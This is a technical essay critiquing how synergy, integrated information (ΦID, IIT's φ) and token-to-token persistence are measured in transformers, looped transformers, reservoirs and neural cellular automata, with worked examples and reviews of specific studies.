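At each token, a head in layer 3 finishes before a head in layer 20 starts. ΦID treats their norms as simultaneous, so it tests for the lower head's effect on the upper head one token too late. Suppose the lower head holds a fresh random bit at every token and the upper head copies it. The upper head depends entirely on the lower one, yet the TDMI of the pair is zero. The TDMI is also zero if the upper head combines bits from several lower heads, which is the kind of integration a synergistic core is supposed to perform.

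If the bits change slowly, the decomposition gives positive persistent synergy, but the value does not indicate whether one head depends on the other. Let heads A and C each hold an independent bit that flips with probability 0.1 per token, as in the earlier example. Head B, in a higher layer, computes the XOR of the two at the same token. Under MMI, persistent synergy is 1.06 bits for A and C, which are independent, and only 0.85 bits for A and B, although B depends on A. If B copies A instead, persistent synergy is zero and persistent redundancy is 0.53 bits.

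Brain studies have a version of this problem, since signals can travel between regions in much less time than it takes to record a brain image. But brain regions have continuing activity of their own and send signals back to one another directly, whereas a transformer's heads start afresh at each token and directly influence only heads in higher layers.

An analyst could order heads by when they act. In a model with 32 layers, the step from layer 3 to layer 20 at one token would then be 17 layers, and the step from layer 20 to layer 3 at the next token would be 15. This gives every pair a sensible order, but the two heads' states are no longer taken at the same moment, as ΦID requires for both the past and the future.

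### A hundred tokens as a series

With one value per token, 100 tokens give 99 pairs of successive states. To estimate ΦID, the analyst has to pool these pairs as if the series were stationary, but there is good reason to doubt that it is. A grammar correction such as "He goes to school every day" takes six words, so most of a 100-token series must come from what the model writes after finishing the task. A head's activity may well change when the model moves from an answer to an explanation.

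The norm can also drift for a geometric reason. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ earlier tokens, and their value vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions. The average of these vectors has a length proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If the prompt has 10 tokens and the model writes 100 more, the head's norm falls by a factor of about 3.3 during the series. Two such heads would decline together and get a high redundancy score, even if they responded to different features of the text. Real heads rarely spread their attention so evenly, and the directions of real value vectors are related, so the size of this effect has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues put each series on a common scale, but this does not remove the trend.

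Drift can also create synergy. Suppose one unit is on only in the second half of a 100-token series, and another only in the second and fourth quarters. When the tokens are pooled, the two units are almost independent, and each predicts its own next state very well because it seldom changes. This fixed schedule alone gives them a persistent synergy of about 1.7 bits under MMI.

Short series also cause problems when activity changes slowly, because neighbouring values then carry much of the same information. Two unrelated series of 100 independent values typically show a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. If each series has a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next, the typical chance correlation rises to about 0.3. Averaging a score over many prompts reduces its noise, but the effects of chance correlations do not cancel, because mutual information cannot be negative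 and correlations of either sign raise it.

Zhang and colleagues accept series with as few as five time steps, which give only four pairs of successive states. The Gaussian estimate needs the covariances of four variables, the states of two heads at one step and at the next. Subtracting the means leaves four data points that span at most three dimensions, so the covariance matrix is singular and the estimated TDMI is infinite. Answers that short may be rare, but a minimum of five steps is too low to prevent this.

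The null model suggested earlier for the token axis pairs heads from different texts. It also preserves any drift that comes with a growing context, so it would show how much of the scores these effects explain. Neither Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe this comparison in their methods, and neither group reports a stationarity test or results at a second lag.

Such checks are practical. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl that measured synergy in groups of language-model agents. Riedl compared the synergy scores with permuted data and with a null model for autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its recent past, and repeated the analysis with a second redundancy measure and with the early rounds alone. For attention heads, the null model is the most important of these checks, because autocorrelation alone can raise the synergy score.

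## How far activity persists from token to token

Activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other partly because neighbouring text often shares a topic. A unit that responds to sport, for example, stays active through a paragraph about football. The network adds to the resemblance because it computes the state at each token from all the tokens so far, so the states at tokens 100 and 101 have 100 tokens of input in common.

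Much of the persistence can come from the network rather than the text. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a text of random, unrelated tokens, its output at token $n$ is the average of $n$ random vectors. Its output $k$ tokens later averages the same $n$ vectors with $k$ new ones. Although the tokens are unrelated, the correlation between the two outputs is $\sqrt{n/(n+k)}$. For $n=100$, that is 0.995 at a lag of one token and 0.71 at a lag of 100.

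Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this resemblance with an autocorrelation function:

$$c_\ell(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big]$$

Here $\phi^{(\ell)}_t$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ at token $t$, after subtracting the average for that position and scaling to a mean squared length of 1. $T$ is a fixed reference token and $\tau$ is the lag. The average is taken over many separate texts, so the estimate, unlike the pooled series in the ΦID studies, does not require activity to be stationary along a text.

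### Artificial text with a known structure

Cagnetta and Acevedo began with artificial sentences so that they would know in advance what could persist. Each sentence starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of 32 symbols, each with eight possible replacements. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so the tokens determine the whole tree. The hidden symbols above the tokens stand in for phrases and topics, since those higher up generate longer stretches of text.

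Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on such sentences until its predictions were close to the best possible. A network can identify a hidden symbol once it has read all the tokens under it, and the symbol stays useful until the next larger unit is complete. At token 31, three finished symbols matter for predicting the last token: those above tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. The network could identify them at tokens 30, 28 and 24, so if it keeps them, they should contribute to the autocorrelation up to lags of 1, 3 and 7. The measured curve for layer 4 does fall in steps, dropping by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

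They then fitted each activation as a sum of vectors, one for each token and hidden symbol in the tree, and calculated how much of the autocorrelation comes from the network encoding the same symbol in similar directions at both positions. In layer 4, the predicted codes account for 55–95% of the measured correlation, depending on the lag. The three symbols above supply 74–83% at lags 4 to 7 but only 32–52% at lags 1 to 3. At those short lags, another 30–44% comes from a remainder that no sum of single-symbol codes can capture. This remainder is relevant to synergy because it includes whatever the network computes from several symbols jointly.

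Before training, the autocorrelation was the same at every lag and rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this correlation to nearly even attention, which gives all positions a common average of the early tokens. The autocorrelation is far below 0.995 because the residual stream also contains each token's own vector. Training removed this flat component, and the steps then appeared one at a time as the model learned each level of the tree. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

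### Ordinary text

Cagnetta and Acevedo repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, using two standard collections of English text. In every model, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at any lag, though the curves for Pythia's layers cross in places. Autocorrelation faded within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, while in the deepest it reached a plateau that spanned the whole text.

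The plateau is a constant offset shared by all the tokens of a text, as they would share if the network encoded the text's subject throughout. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the order of the recorded activations within each text, only the offset remained. After they removed it by subtracting each text's average activation, the autocorrelation summed over lags grew through the first half of the network and roughly levelled off in the second. How much persistence grows with depth therefore depends on whether the offset counts as persistence.

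Nobody knows the hidden symbols behind ordinary text, so they used features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people can often interpret those directions. A feature's persistence is the number of consecutive tokens on which it is active. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8. After shuffling within each text, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so most of the growth depends on when features are active, not how often. An average of 1.8 tokens is still brief, so the long correlations must depend a good deal on the minority of features that stay active for tens of tokens.

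A further test used stretches of text where a persistent feature was active, and removed that feature's direction from the activations at every token except the last. This lowered the average correlation with the last token by about 3% in Gemma 2 9B and by 12–13% in Pythia-160M. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist changed the correlation by at most 0.7%. Removing all active features at once lowered it by 44–68%, depending on the model and the text.

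The contrast with the control feature partly follows from the calculation itself. Removing a direction $w$ of length 1 from $\phi_t$ changes its dot product with the last activation $\phi_e$ by $-(\phi_t\cdot w)(\phi_e\cdot w)$. If a feature is absent at the last token, the second factor is small and so is the change, regardless of the feature's activity at other tokens. The persistent features also tended to be stronger. In Gemma 2 9B they made up a median of 1.2% of the squared length of the activation, against 0.29% for the controls. The calculation edits recorded vectors without running the model again, so it shows where the correlation lies but not whether the model uses the persistent features.

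### A process with known dynamics

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on text from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can hold a belief, which is a list $\eta$ of probabilities for the hidden states. After token $x$, the correct new belief is

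$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old one and the latest token, so beliefs form a Markov chain along the text. Token position is then the time of a process whose dynamics are known.

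Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's last residual stream to the correct beliefs, and it reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the map, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure does not create the fractal by itself.

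When the dynamics are known, we can calculate how much persistence to expect. The Mess3 hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05, so its autocorrelation is multiplied by 0.85 with each token. Each state emits its most likely token only 85% of the time, and this noise lowers the tokens' autocorrelation to 0.51 at lag 1. For an ideal observer with a long context, the belief's autocorrelation at lag 1 is also 0.85, because the next belief is on average the current one moved forward by one step of the process.

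A layer that held only the current token would therefore score 0.51, and one that held only the belief would score 0.85. To get from the first score to the second, the network has to combine many noisy tokens. But the process that produced the text determines the second score, so a network trained on a slower process would score higher for doing the same job.

Another process studied by Shai and colleagues emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so the autocorrelation of the text is zero at every lag. An observer can still work out the position in the three-token cycle, and can hold 36 different beliefs along the way. Shai and colleagues could read these beliefs from the activations of all layers taken together but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the correct ones ($R^2=0.95$),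 but poorly matched differences in the next-token prediction ($R^2=0.31$).

Once the observer knows the position in the cycle, the autocorrelation of the belief is −0.29 at lags 1 and 2 and 0.57 at lag 3. These values add up to zero. A study that used only lag 1, or only the sum over a cycle, would miss the pattern. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that their sum could cancel in this way, but report that it did not in the language models.

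Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. For ordinary language, the correct belief is far too large to calculate. They also did not test whether the network carries out the update in the formula. A transformer may instead compute each belief afresh from the stored context. If so, each belief would predict the next without producing it.

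### How far one word's influence reaches

Changing the text and measuring how the activations change avoids some of this ambiguity. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced one word in a passage with another likely word and recorded how much each unit's activation changed at that position and at later ones. The average change at each distance, divided by the change at distance zero, is the unit's integration window. Only one word differs between the two runs, so the later changes must come through the network rather than from correlations within the text.

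In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the best description of the windows was a mixture of two curves:

$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

$\Delta$ is the distance from the replaced word. The exponential part fades quickly, and the power law has a long tail. In layer 2, the median rate $b$ was 4.386, so the exponential part drops to about 1% after one position. In layer 6, $b$ was 0.697, so about half remains after one position. The weight $c$ of the power law rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Later layers therefore respond to more distant words, which fits the longer autocorrelations that Cagnetta and Acevedo found. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat beyond distance zero.

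Even this measure depends on the text. In the later layers, a word's influence dropped at the end of its sentence, although Skrill and Norman-Haignere had removed all punctuation. The measure also tracks how an input word affects later activations, whereas ΦID analyzes the information that activations carry about their own later values. A unit can respond to each word for only one token and still have high autocorrelation if the text changes slowly, like the copying network in the earlier example.

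### Separating the network from the text

A token-time measure describes the network and the text together, and in simple cases no analysis of the recorded activity can separate them. Suppose some property of the text has a correlation of $\rho$ from one token to the next, falling by the same factor with each further token. A head averages this property over the past with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token. The lag-1 autocorrelation of its output is

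$$\frac{\lambda+\rho}{1+\lambda\rho}$$

With $\lambda=0.9$ and $\rho=0.5$, the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.97. Swapping the two values leaves the autocorrelation unchanged at every lag, so it can't be used to distinguish a long-memory head processing fast-changing text from a short-memory head processing slow-changing text.

Shuffling the text before the model reads it would tell the two heads apart. With $\rho$ reduced to zero, the autocorrelation is 0.9 for the first head and 0.5 for the second. The shuffle has to come before the model runs, because shuffling recorded activations destroys both kinds of persistence. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) uses a similar control. It scrambles the tokens that precede a 30-token target, leaves the target alone, and measures how well Llama 3.1 8B predicts it. The paper uses the model only as an instrument and treats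 the result as a property of the language, whereas studies of emergence treat measurements along a text as properties of the model.

A trained model may behave differently on scrambled text, which limits what this control can show. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports a bias towards recent positions in models where some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. The bias also appeared with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. But for one of the two position encodings used within those windows, random tokens obscured the effect of window size, probably because they disturbed what the model had learned.

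The complementary control keeps the text and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Riedl and Rosas cite the absence of a synergistic core in randomly initialised networks as evidence that models learn it. Because the core is a pattern of ranks, its absence is weak evidence of how much synergy there is. If all the heads in an untrained network attend almost evenly, their outputs are all very persistent, and there is no reason to expect a ranking of the heads to peak anywhere. The raw synergy values for trained and untrained networks on the same fixed text would be more informative.

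Measuring synergy also requires a baseline with matched autocorrelation, such as the null model described earlier, which pairs heads from different texts. This null model does not separate the effects of the network from those of the text, so it must be used with the shuffled text and the untrained network.

Measuring at several lags shows whether a result depends on one timescale. *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language* splits the variation of contextual embeddings along a text into slow and fast components. The strength of these components followed a power law with an exponent near 5/3 over periods of roughly 10 to 100 tokens. The curve was almost the same for human and AI text. A power law has no characteristic timescale, so this result gives no reason to prefer one lag over another within that range.

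### Persistence and the synergy peak

If the middle-layer synergy peak that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found came only from heads predicting themselves, persistence should peak in the middle layers too. But the autocorrelations that Cagnetta and Acevedo report keep growing almost to the last layer, which at first seems to count against this explanation.

Autocorrelation measured after subtracting each text's average is a better comparison, though, because ΦID is computed on one response at a time, and anything constant throughout the response contributes nothing to it. With the average subtracted, autocorrelation levels off in the second half of the network, and in Gemma 2 9B it declines slightly. For the artificial sentences, it peaked in layer 3 of 5 and fell to about a tenth of that by layer 5, as the network shifted from storing finished symbols to predicting the next ones. These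 profiles are closer to a middle-layer peak, but in the language models the late decline is small or absent.

The two studies also measure different things. Cagnetta and Acevedo use whole activation vectors from the residual stream, which accumulates the output of all earlier layers, so persistence in a late layer can be inherited from earlier ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only the length of each head's own output, which can persist when its direction does not, or change when its direction persists. The synergy score also subtracts a rank for redundancy, so late heads that persist together could score low even if each head's norm predicts its own later values well. Neither study can therefore confirm or refute the other's findings. The missing measurement is the autocorrelation of each head's norm, taken from the same responses as the synergy scores and compared with them layer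 by layer.

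## Integrated information in a single pass and in the token loop

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, requires the parts of a system to influence one another in both directions. The measures in the earlier sections don't require this. IIT identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), a claim many researchers dispute. Whatever Φ means, it is calculated from a set of units and a time step, and in a neural network researchers can choose both.

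### What Φ measures

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set out the calculation for small networks of on/off units that all update together. The current state of such a network makes some previous states and some next states more likely than others. To find out how much of this depends on the system being whole, the method cuts connections between its parts, which means replacing the signals they carry with random noise. If $L_C$ is the loss that a cut $C$ causes and $e_C$ is the number of connections it severs, then

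$$C^*=\arg\min_C\frac{L_C}{e_C},\qquad \varphi=\min\{I,\,L_{C^*}\}$$

The method finds the cut that does the least damage per connection and reports that cut's total damage. $I$ is an upper limit that depends on the current state's most likely cause and effect. IIT 4.0, the version used here, writes this score as lowercase φ and reserves Φ for a sum over the system's whole causal structure. Like EI, φ treats all past states as equally likely, so it describes the update rule rather than the data.

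In a system of two units that copy each other, each with a 90% chance of copying correctly, cutting one of the two connections loses 0.69 bits. This is more than the upper limit on φ, which is $-\log_2 0.81 \approx 0.30$ bits, where 0.81 is the chance that both copies are correct. φ is therefore 0.30 bits.

A feedforward network has zero integrated information because its first layer receives nothing from the later layers, so a cut in that direction removes no connections. Leaving the first layer out of the system doesn't change the result, because the second layer then receives nothing from the rest of the system. The feedforward measure that Marrow and colleagues calculated for small classifiers avoids this result by dropping the requirement for feedback.

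If the two units never made a mistake, the upper limit on φ would be $-\log_2 1=0$, so φ would also be zero. The formula that He and colleagues derive for their four-unit networks also gives zero in the absence of mistakes. A trained network with fixed weights normally computes without noise, so if a similar limit applies, its φ would be zero on any time axis until something random, such as the choice of tokens, enters the system.

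### Turning steps into layers

If the two units run for three steps, the first unit ends up with the second unit's starting value with probability 0.756, because a copying error can occur at each step. A feedforward network with four layers of two units, in which each unit copies the opposite unit in the previous layer with 90% reliability, gives the same outputs with the same probabilities in its last layer. Each time step becomes a layer, and φ falls from 0.30 bits to 0.

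EI is 1.06 bits for both one step of the recurrent pair and one layer of the unrolled network, because the map from one state to the next is the same. Ψ and the ΦID terms do not change either, if the starting states are the same. φ falls only because the calculation now treats the network as eight separate units. An analyst who used depth as time, and counted the two units in every layer as the same two units, would recover the original update rule and a φ of 0.30 bits.

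He and colleagues prove that any network of this kind, with $n$ units running for $T$ steps, can be unrolled into a feedforward network with $n(T+1)$ units, the same output probabilities at step $T$, and a φ of zero.

They also give a pair of networks with four units each. In one, each unit computes the parity of the other three, with some errors. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before. If we set the first unit of either network and read the output two steps later, the output matches the input with probability 0.578, whatever states the other units were in. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the parity network and 0 for the chain. The two networks' outputs differ at other delays, such as one step or three.

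In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues based an objection to IIT, known as the unfolding argument, on unrolling. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do. If a recurrent system and its feedforward equivalent behave identically, no such experiment can show that the recurrence matters, so a theory that requires recurrence for consciousness is either false or untestable.

### The same states under different labels

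A defender of Φ could answer that the unrolled network is a poor comparison because it needs many more units, and that Φ may track how efficiently a system does its job. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, designed their argument to rule out this reply. Krohn and Rhodes had already proved that every finite automaton has a version in which influence runs one way only, but that version may need extra states. Hanson and Walker looked for systems whose one-way version has exactly as many states as the original.

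A two-bit system can illustrate the idea. At each step, the new A is the old B, and the new B is the opposite of the old A. The system cycles through four states. Now relabel those states by keeping A and replacing B with the parity of A and B:

| Step | Original (A, B) | Relabelled (A, A⊕B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the original system, A and B each depend on the other. In the relabelled system, the second bit flips at every step regardless of the first, so influence runs only from the second bit to the first, and Φ for the pair is zero. In the version of IIT that Hanson and Walker used, which lacks the limit that penalises noise-free systems, Φ for the original pair is above zero. The two systems have the same number of states and go through them in the same order, so EI is 2 bits for both.

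Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory of consciousness should not depend on such labels. Their method works only for systems whose states can be divided into groups that stay together as the system changes. Here the groups are the states of even parity and the states of odd parity.

Supporters of IIT reply that the labels are not arbitrary if they describe physical parts. Two circuits built to these two designs would have different wiring, and in IIT the wiring matters, not the function it computes. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) explains that, for the same reason, a computer simulation of a system would not be expected to share the system's Φ under IIT. The reply is consistent, but it makes Φ hard to apply to neural networks as researchers usually describe them. The "units" of a trained model are numbers in memory, and different programs can compute the same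 numbers on differently organised hardware.

### What an experiment can establish about φ

He and colleagues agree that outputs alone cannot distinguish their two four-unit networks, which give identical data at the chosen delay. But recording one more unit, at the step in between, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds. They take the unfolding argument to show only that behaviour cannot decide between two mechanisms. Their result answers the claim that the difference is unobservable, but it does not show that the difference has anything to do with consciousness, a question their paper leaves aside.

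Recording only part of a network may not be enough to determine its φ. If one of the four units goes unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. No four-unit network can score above 1.21 bits, so such recordings barely constrain φ.

Even with complete access, φ can jump. When all four units of the parity network are equally reliable, at about 82%, φ is 1.13 bits. If one unit is very slightly less reliable, φ drops to 0.33 bits. This happens because the method selects a cut by its damage per connection, but φ is the cut's total damage, so a tiny change can switch the selection from a large cut to a small one. Models fitted to about 260,000 observed transitions predicted almost perfectly, yet 1% of these models gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20%.

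He and colleagues therefore recommend testing claims such as "φ is above 1 bit" instead of estimating its exact value. For a four-unit network, one such test needed a median of about 39,000 transitions. They calculated φ only for networks of four and five units. They also tested language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but only to find which attention heads a task depends on.

### Transformers argued from their architecture

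Shardlow and Przybyła were responding to claims that Google's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. They argued from the model's design rather than calculating Φ, because the standard software's running time grows as $n\,53^n$ for $n$ units.

A single pass through the layers is feedforward, so it has zero integrated information by the elimination described above, provided each layer counts as a separate set of units. For the token loop, some argue that successive passes are linked by only one word, so an analyst could cut the process between passes with little loss. They compare the passes to two people in conversation, who do not form a single conscious system by exchanging words.

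The stored context also links one pass to the next and holds far more data than a word, but it passes influence only from lower layers to higher ones. Only the chosen word returns from the last layer to the first, so Shardlow and Przybyła are right about the feedback. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits.

The comparison with a conversation fails because IIT counts a set of units as one system only if no overlapping set scores higher. Two people in conversation do not count as one system because each brain alone scores far higher than the pair. A single pass of a transformer scores zero, so it would not outrank the loop that contains it. The narrow link between passes therefore supports a low score for the whole loop, but not a score of zero. For the physical machine, Shardlow and Przybyła argue separately that computers consist of modules with few connections between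 them.

### Transformers measured token by token

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, and Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, did calculate numbers. Both used one token as the time step, but they chose very different states:

| Study | State | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
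| Miyanishi and Mitani | The chosen token, which joins the context | TDMI minus what each of two parts predicts about its own future | Negative for GPT-2 Medium |
| Li | Four on/off values derived from a model's token vectors | Φ in IIT 3.0 and 4.0 | No significant sign of "consciousness" |

Miyanishi and Mitani say their measure cannot be computed within a pass, because nothing there updates a previous state. This limit comes from their choice of time axis. With layers as time steps, the same formula gives 1 bit for the XOR layer in the earlier example, although that layer is feedforward and has a Φ of zero. Their measure, the whole-minus-sum version of integrated information, does not require feedback, so it cannot replace Φ on this question.

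Miyanishi and Mitani trained GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text and attribute the negative result to the model's limited capacity. A more likely reason is redundancy, which can make this measure negative however capable the system is. They also do not specify what they divided into two parts, which makes the value hard to interpret.

They were mainly interested in a hypothetical superintelligence that raises its own score on such a measure while still predicting text well. To link the two goals, they argue that when the measure is large, the parts' contributions must be negligible, which does not follow. If the whole carries 100 bits and the parts account for 60, the measure is 40 bits, which is large but far below the whole's 100. In their experiment, the parts' contributions exceeded the whole. The measure correlated closely with prediction quality during training, but the training objective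 combined the two, so this is weak evidence of a general link. They call the result preliminary.

Li used people's responses to theory-of-mind tests, which assess how well someone infers what others believe or intend, rather than text generated by a model. Li ran the questions and answers through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. For each token of an answer, Li calculated a weighted average of the question's token vectors, giving more weight to those that matched the answer token. Li reduced these averages to the four directions in which they varied most and recorded whether each value was above or below its mean. This gives 16 possible states, and Li estimated the transition rule from the order in which the states occurred.

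Li tested whether Φ distinguished good answers from poor ones and found no statistically significant indication that it did. This negative result differs in kind from Shardlow and Przybyła's, because Φ could be well above zero for every answer and still fail to track quality. Li does not treat the absolute value of Φ as meaningful, and says that even a positive result would not have shown that the representations were conscious.

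Li's state has a more basic problem. IIT defines Φ by what happens when someone sets a system's state, but Li calculates the four values at each token from vectors the model has already produced, so changing the values at one token would not change those at the next. By IIT's standard, the four values therefore have no causal power over their future. The estimated rule describes regularity in the text and in the model's response to it.

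The copying network shows that such a rule can mislead. Suppose its input bits follow the A and B rule from the relabelling example, with occasional errors. A transition rule estimated from the network's second layer would match the rule of an integrated pair and give a positive Φ, although the network carries nothing from one token to the next.

Li also joined the series from separate answers when more data were needed. Unless Li excluded the joins, each one adds a transition that did not occur in any answer. φ can also change sharply when the transition rule changes slightly, so a φ score computed from a rule estimated on short texts may be unreliable even if the rule predicts well.

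### Transformers that repeat a block

In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights. Looped transformers instead run the same block several times for each token, feeding the block's output back in as its input:

$$h_{r+1}=F(h_r,e)$$

Here $h_r$ is the state after $r$ repetitions, $e$ is the embedded text, and $F$ is the same at every repetition. Depth is then time-homogeneous, so pooling data from different repetitions no longer mixes different update rules.

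Pooling still requires stationarity, which a looped model may well lack. If the repetitions converge, successive states become more alike. For a coordinate that follows $h_{r+1}=0.5\,h_r+x$, where the starting value and the input $x$ are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, the correlation between successive states rises from 0.45 at the first repetition to 0.96 at the second and 0.996 at the third. Two such coordinates that never interact would have a persistent synergy under MMI of 0.22, 2.45 and 4.74 nats at these repetitions, and these scores reflect only how little the states are changing.

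Φ depends on how we count the units. If the repeated block is one set of units that updates its own state, it has feedback and Φ can be above zero. If each repetition counts as a new layer, the network is a feedforward stack whose layers have equal weights, and Φ is zero. The outputs are the same either way, as they were for the two units and their unrolled version. The same hardware can also run the network under either description, so the theory's appeal to physical structure doesn't settle which one to use.

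Even on the first description, the whole sequence has zero integrated information in a model that generates text from left to right. Later positions receive information from earlier ones but never influence them, however often the block repeats, so cutting the connections from later positions to earlier ones changes nothing. Any integration must be within a single position, where the coordinates can affect one another in both directions from one repetition to the next.

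Repetition in depth is also separate from recurrence by step, in which a network carries its state from one token to the next. A model can have either, both or neither. If a model repeats its block $R$ times per token, analysts could number all the updates in one sequence, with $R$ steps in depth for each step along the token axis. They should not pool updates across the boundaries between tokens, because the rule changes there, as new text arrives and the state may start afresh.

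A looped transformer that generates ordinary text still passes only one word from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. If it passed its final vector instead, the link would carry thousands of numbers, and Shardlow and Przybyła's argument about the narrow link would no longer apply. Their argument about a single pass would still depend on whether the loop's repetitions count as one block or as many layers.

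## Recurrent networks and agents that run in time

Some networks have a built-in time step. At each step, the same units update by the same rule, starting from their previous values. Researchers therefore don't have to decide whether layers or tokens count as time, and they can follow the same unit from one step to the next. This means these networks can serve as a standard for the others, though they differ in whether a unit's next value comes from the network itself, an outside signal, or a world that the network acts on.

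### A system with no outside input

In a cellular automaton, cells on a grid repeatedly update by one rule that depends only on nearby cells. In a growing neural cellular automaton, that rule is a small trained network. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained eight of these automata to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell and to repair it after damage. Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. At every step, the rule computes a small change from the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood and adds it to the channels. Each cell skips this update with probability 0.2.

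The grid receives no outside input, so its current state determines the probability of each possible next state. The system is Markovian and time-homogeneous, and its parts persist. Masumori and colleagues also ran the automata for about 1,000 steps before recording, which makes it more plausible that the series are stationary.

They applied ΦID, with MMI and a lag of one step, to every pair of channels within a cell. Persistent synergy was the largest of the three terms they report. Unique information was about half as large, and redundancy was smaller by a factor of about ten. They conclude that the channels combine integrated and specialised processing. But two unrelated channels would give similar ratios. In the earlier table for idle units, persistent synergy is $2a$, each unique term is $a$ and persistent redundancy is 0. The channels should also predict their own next values, because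 each new value is the old one plus a small change, or exactly the old one if the cell skips its update. Pairing channels from different automata would show how much synergy remains after accounting for this self-prediction.

All three terms rose after damage, which Masumori and colleagues interpret as stronger coupling during repair. They may be right, but a slow return to normal values also makes each channel easier to predict from its own past, and channels that return together become redundant with each other.

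Their intervention is better evidence that repair is a collective process. They blocked all small updates outside a circle around the wound and widened the circle until recovery was no longer significantly worse than normal. This required a radius of 14 cells, which covers about 74% of the living cells. Distant cells therefore contribute to the repair, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how the ΦID terms are interpreted.

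### A network driven by an outside signal

A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay fixed, while training adjusts only the layers that read its state. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Hardik Rajpal and Dan Goodman used a reservoir of 500 neurons with the update rule

$$Y_t=h\tanh(W_{\text{res}}Y_{t-1}+W_{\text{in}}X_t+b)+(1-h)\,Y_{t-1}$$

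where $Y_t$ is the state of the neurons, $X_t$ is the input and $h$ sets how quickly old activity fades. A trainable bottleneck layer compresses the 500 values into a few, and a linear readout uses these to predict the next input.

The inputs came from three-variable systems, most of them chaotic. Rajpal and Goodman used a random rotation to turn each system's variables into ten signals and added noise, so the network had to extract a simple motion from a complicated input. They trained it on three systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three systems not used in training. Without a bottleneck, the network fitted the training data but failed both tests. A bottleneck of ten units, as many as the input signals, gave the lowest error.

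Rajpal and Goodman computed Ψ at each epoch of training, at a lag of one step. The macro-variable $V$ was the bottleneck's activity along the three directions in which it varied most, and the parts were the 500 reservoir neurons. Over 100 epochs, the prediction error kept falling, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value. They connect this reversal with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise some time after it has fitted its training data.

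As in the earlier studies that followed a measure through training, epochs only order the values, while the lag is measured in recurrent steps. The two are unusually easy to separate here because training never changes the reservoir. Its neurons respond identically to the same input at epoch 1 and epoch 100, so any change in Ψ must come from the bottleneck extracting a different summary of the same activity, not from the reservoir becoming more emergent.

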